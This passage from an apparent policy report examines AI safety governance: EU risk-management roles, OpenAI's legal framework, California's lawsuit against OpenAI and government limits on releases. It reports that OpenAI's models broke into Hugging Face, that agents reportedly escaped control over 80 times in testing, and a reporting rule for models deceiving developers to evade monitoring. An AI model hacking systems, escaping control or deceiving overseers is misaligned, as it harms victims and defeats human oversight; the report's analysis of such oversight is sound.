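| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or product, and the managers under them |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
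| Assurance that the process is adequate | An internal auditor or similar, who reports to the board, with outside checks as appropriate |

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and its management bodies must oversee how it divides those resources. Third, the company's culture should let staff challenge decisions about risk, and staff should have enough independence and the right incentives to assess risk without bias.

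This is close to the three lines model, with a board committee above it. The rule in the third row matters most for an officer's independence. As chief science officer, Jared Kaplan would fit it poorly if his duties include running research, although Anthropic could give the task to a different executive and keep him as RSO. OpenAI's head of safety might not fit it either, because she reports to a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Signatories can choose another arrangement, but they then lose the presumption and have to show that theirs is adequate.

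Even in the model arrangement, the chief risk officer supports and monitors, and she cannot stop Alder unless the company gives her that power. But she would have a budget, access to information and a place among the executives, which is more than most companies promise in their own frameworks.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission could fine these companies from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. If Alder's maker had revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. A 1 in 30 chance of that fine would cancel the chief executive's $10 million advantage, so a European fine could change a decision that California's penalty would not. In early December the power was only four months old, so an officer could not confidently predict how the Commission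 would use it.

Signatories must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If those records include an officer's written objection, a regulator could read it long after the model's release.

### What OpenAI promised in its legal framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to meet the Californian and European requirements together. The document, which has the same title as Microsoft's framework, is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it needs under the Code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

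| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion |
| Manipulation of people | Not tracked | Included, but without defined risk levels |
| A model at the highest level of hacking ability | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | No stated halt; OpenAI does not deploy the model unless safeguards make the risk acceptable |
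| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or someone he designates | Nobody named; OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix |

The law has widened the range of risks OpenAI covers. The company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 but covers it in the legal document because the European Code includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to persuasion exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release, so a risk officer still has no threshold to cite before a launch.

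OpenAI does much less to identify decision-makers. It makes an American company in its group responsible for complying with SB 53 and an Irish one for complying with the European Code. The Irish company's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI writes that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved" for development and deployment, without saying who approves it. The SAG's recommendations inform the written justification. The Head of Preparedness is listed only among those who may propose changes to the document, and that post was apparently vacant about two months later.

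OpenAI's published version identifies only one of the four European roles, a body for oversight. It identifies no executive who owns the risk, no independent executive who monitors it and no auditor who reports to the board. The full version, which regulators can request, may include the other three, since the Code requires companies to publish only a summary.

The legal document also omits the rule at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which calls for safeguards against misbehaviour when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI promises only to tailor its safeguards to the model "as appropriate". About three and a half months after a watchdog accused it of violating a specific promise, OpenAI designated this vaguer text as the one California can enforce. xAI had promised quantitative thresholds in its August 2025 framework, but it issued a new version on the eve of SB 53 and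 by June 2026 gave no numerical limits.

Both sequences are what one would expect if legal liability made companies write vaguer promises, but they don't prove that it did. OpenAI needed a single document for two sets of rules, and it kept the more specific promises in the Preparedness Framework. Those promises may still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk.

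### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most serious incident of SB 53's first year came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The law did not require OpenAI to report it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Developers generally have to report an incident only if it involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

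California Attorney General Rob Bonta then sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and made misleading public assurances about those safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

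OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that California seemed to be singling the company out, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The count could be far higher if it included every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The state also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, and either order could cost the company much more.

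The lawsuit could give risk staff a stronger argument, because executives must now consider that a prosecutor may quote any written warning they ignore. It could also discourage staff from writing warnings down, or encourage the company to make fewer public assurances. The case is about testing and does not identify anyone who tried to stop a release. If it gets far enough that OpenAI must hand over internal documents, they may show who objected and what happened next, although the state complains that OpenAI has so far supplied mostly public material and redacted messages.

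The Federal Trade Commission has also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, and Iowa's attorney general leads a coalition of 15 states demanding answers from OpenAI, according to Adevărul's *Procurorul General al Californiei deschide o nouă anchetă*, a Romanian article citing Reuters. None of these proceedings is known to have shown a risk officer using the law to delay a launch.

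Two days after the lawsuit, Newsom published proposals for stricter rules. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that his experts want to protect contractors and former employees who report dangers, and to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours. They also suggest that the state, rather than the companies, might assign work to auditors. A METR staff member had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that the state could order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build better AI. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

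### When the government stops a release

The US government has already affected model releases without a statute for that purpose. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare in October, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

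Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the RSO should already have approved the two models, but their approval could not keep the models on the market. OpenAI's SAG might have recommended the same limits on GPT-5.6, stricter limits or none. After the government made its request, outsiders could no longer attribute the limits to the company's own advisers.

Government review could weaken an internal officer more directly if executives substituted it for her judgement. Suppose federal testers examine Alder and raise no objection. The chief executive could answer her concern about the 97% biology filter by pointing out that the government had found nothing wrong, even if the testers had looked only at hacking and never tried the filter.

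The same review could also help her. Alder's maker would need a nearly finished model by 1 February to give the government its full 30 days before 3 March. She would then have more time to test it, and federal testers might confirm her doubts before the company had promised customers a date. It is hard to establish whether either effect has occurred, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

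At the end of September, the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that committed them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. "Robust internal controls" is broad enough to describe either company's rules on releases.
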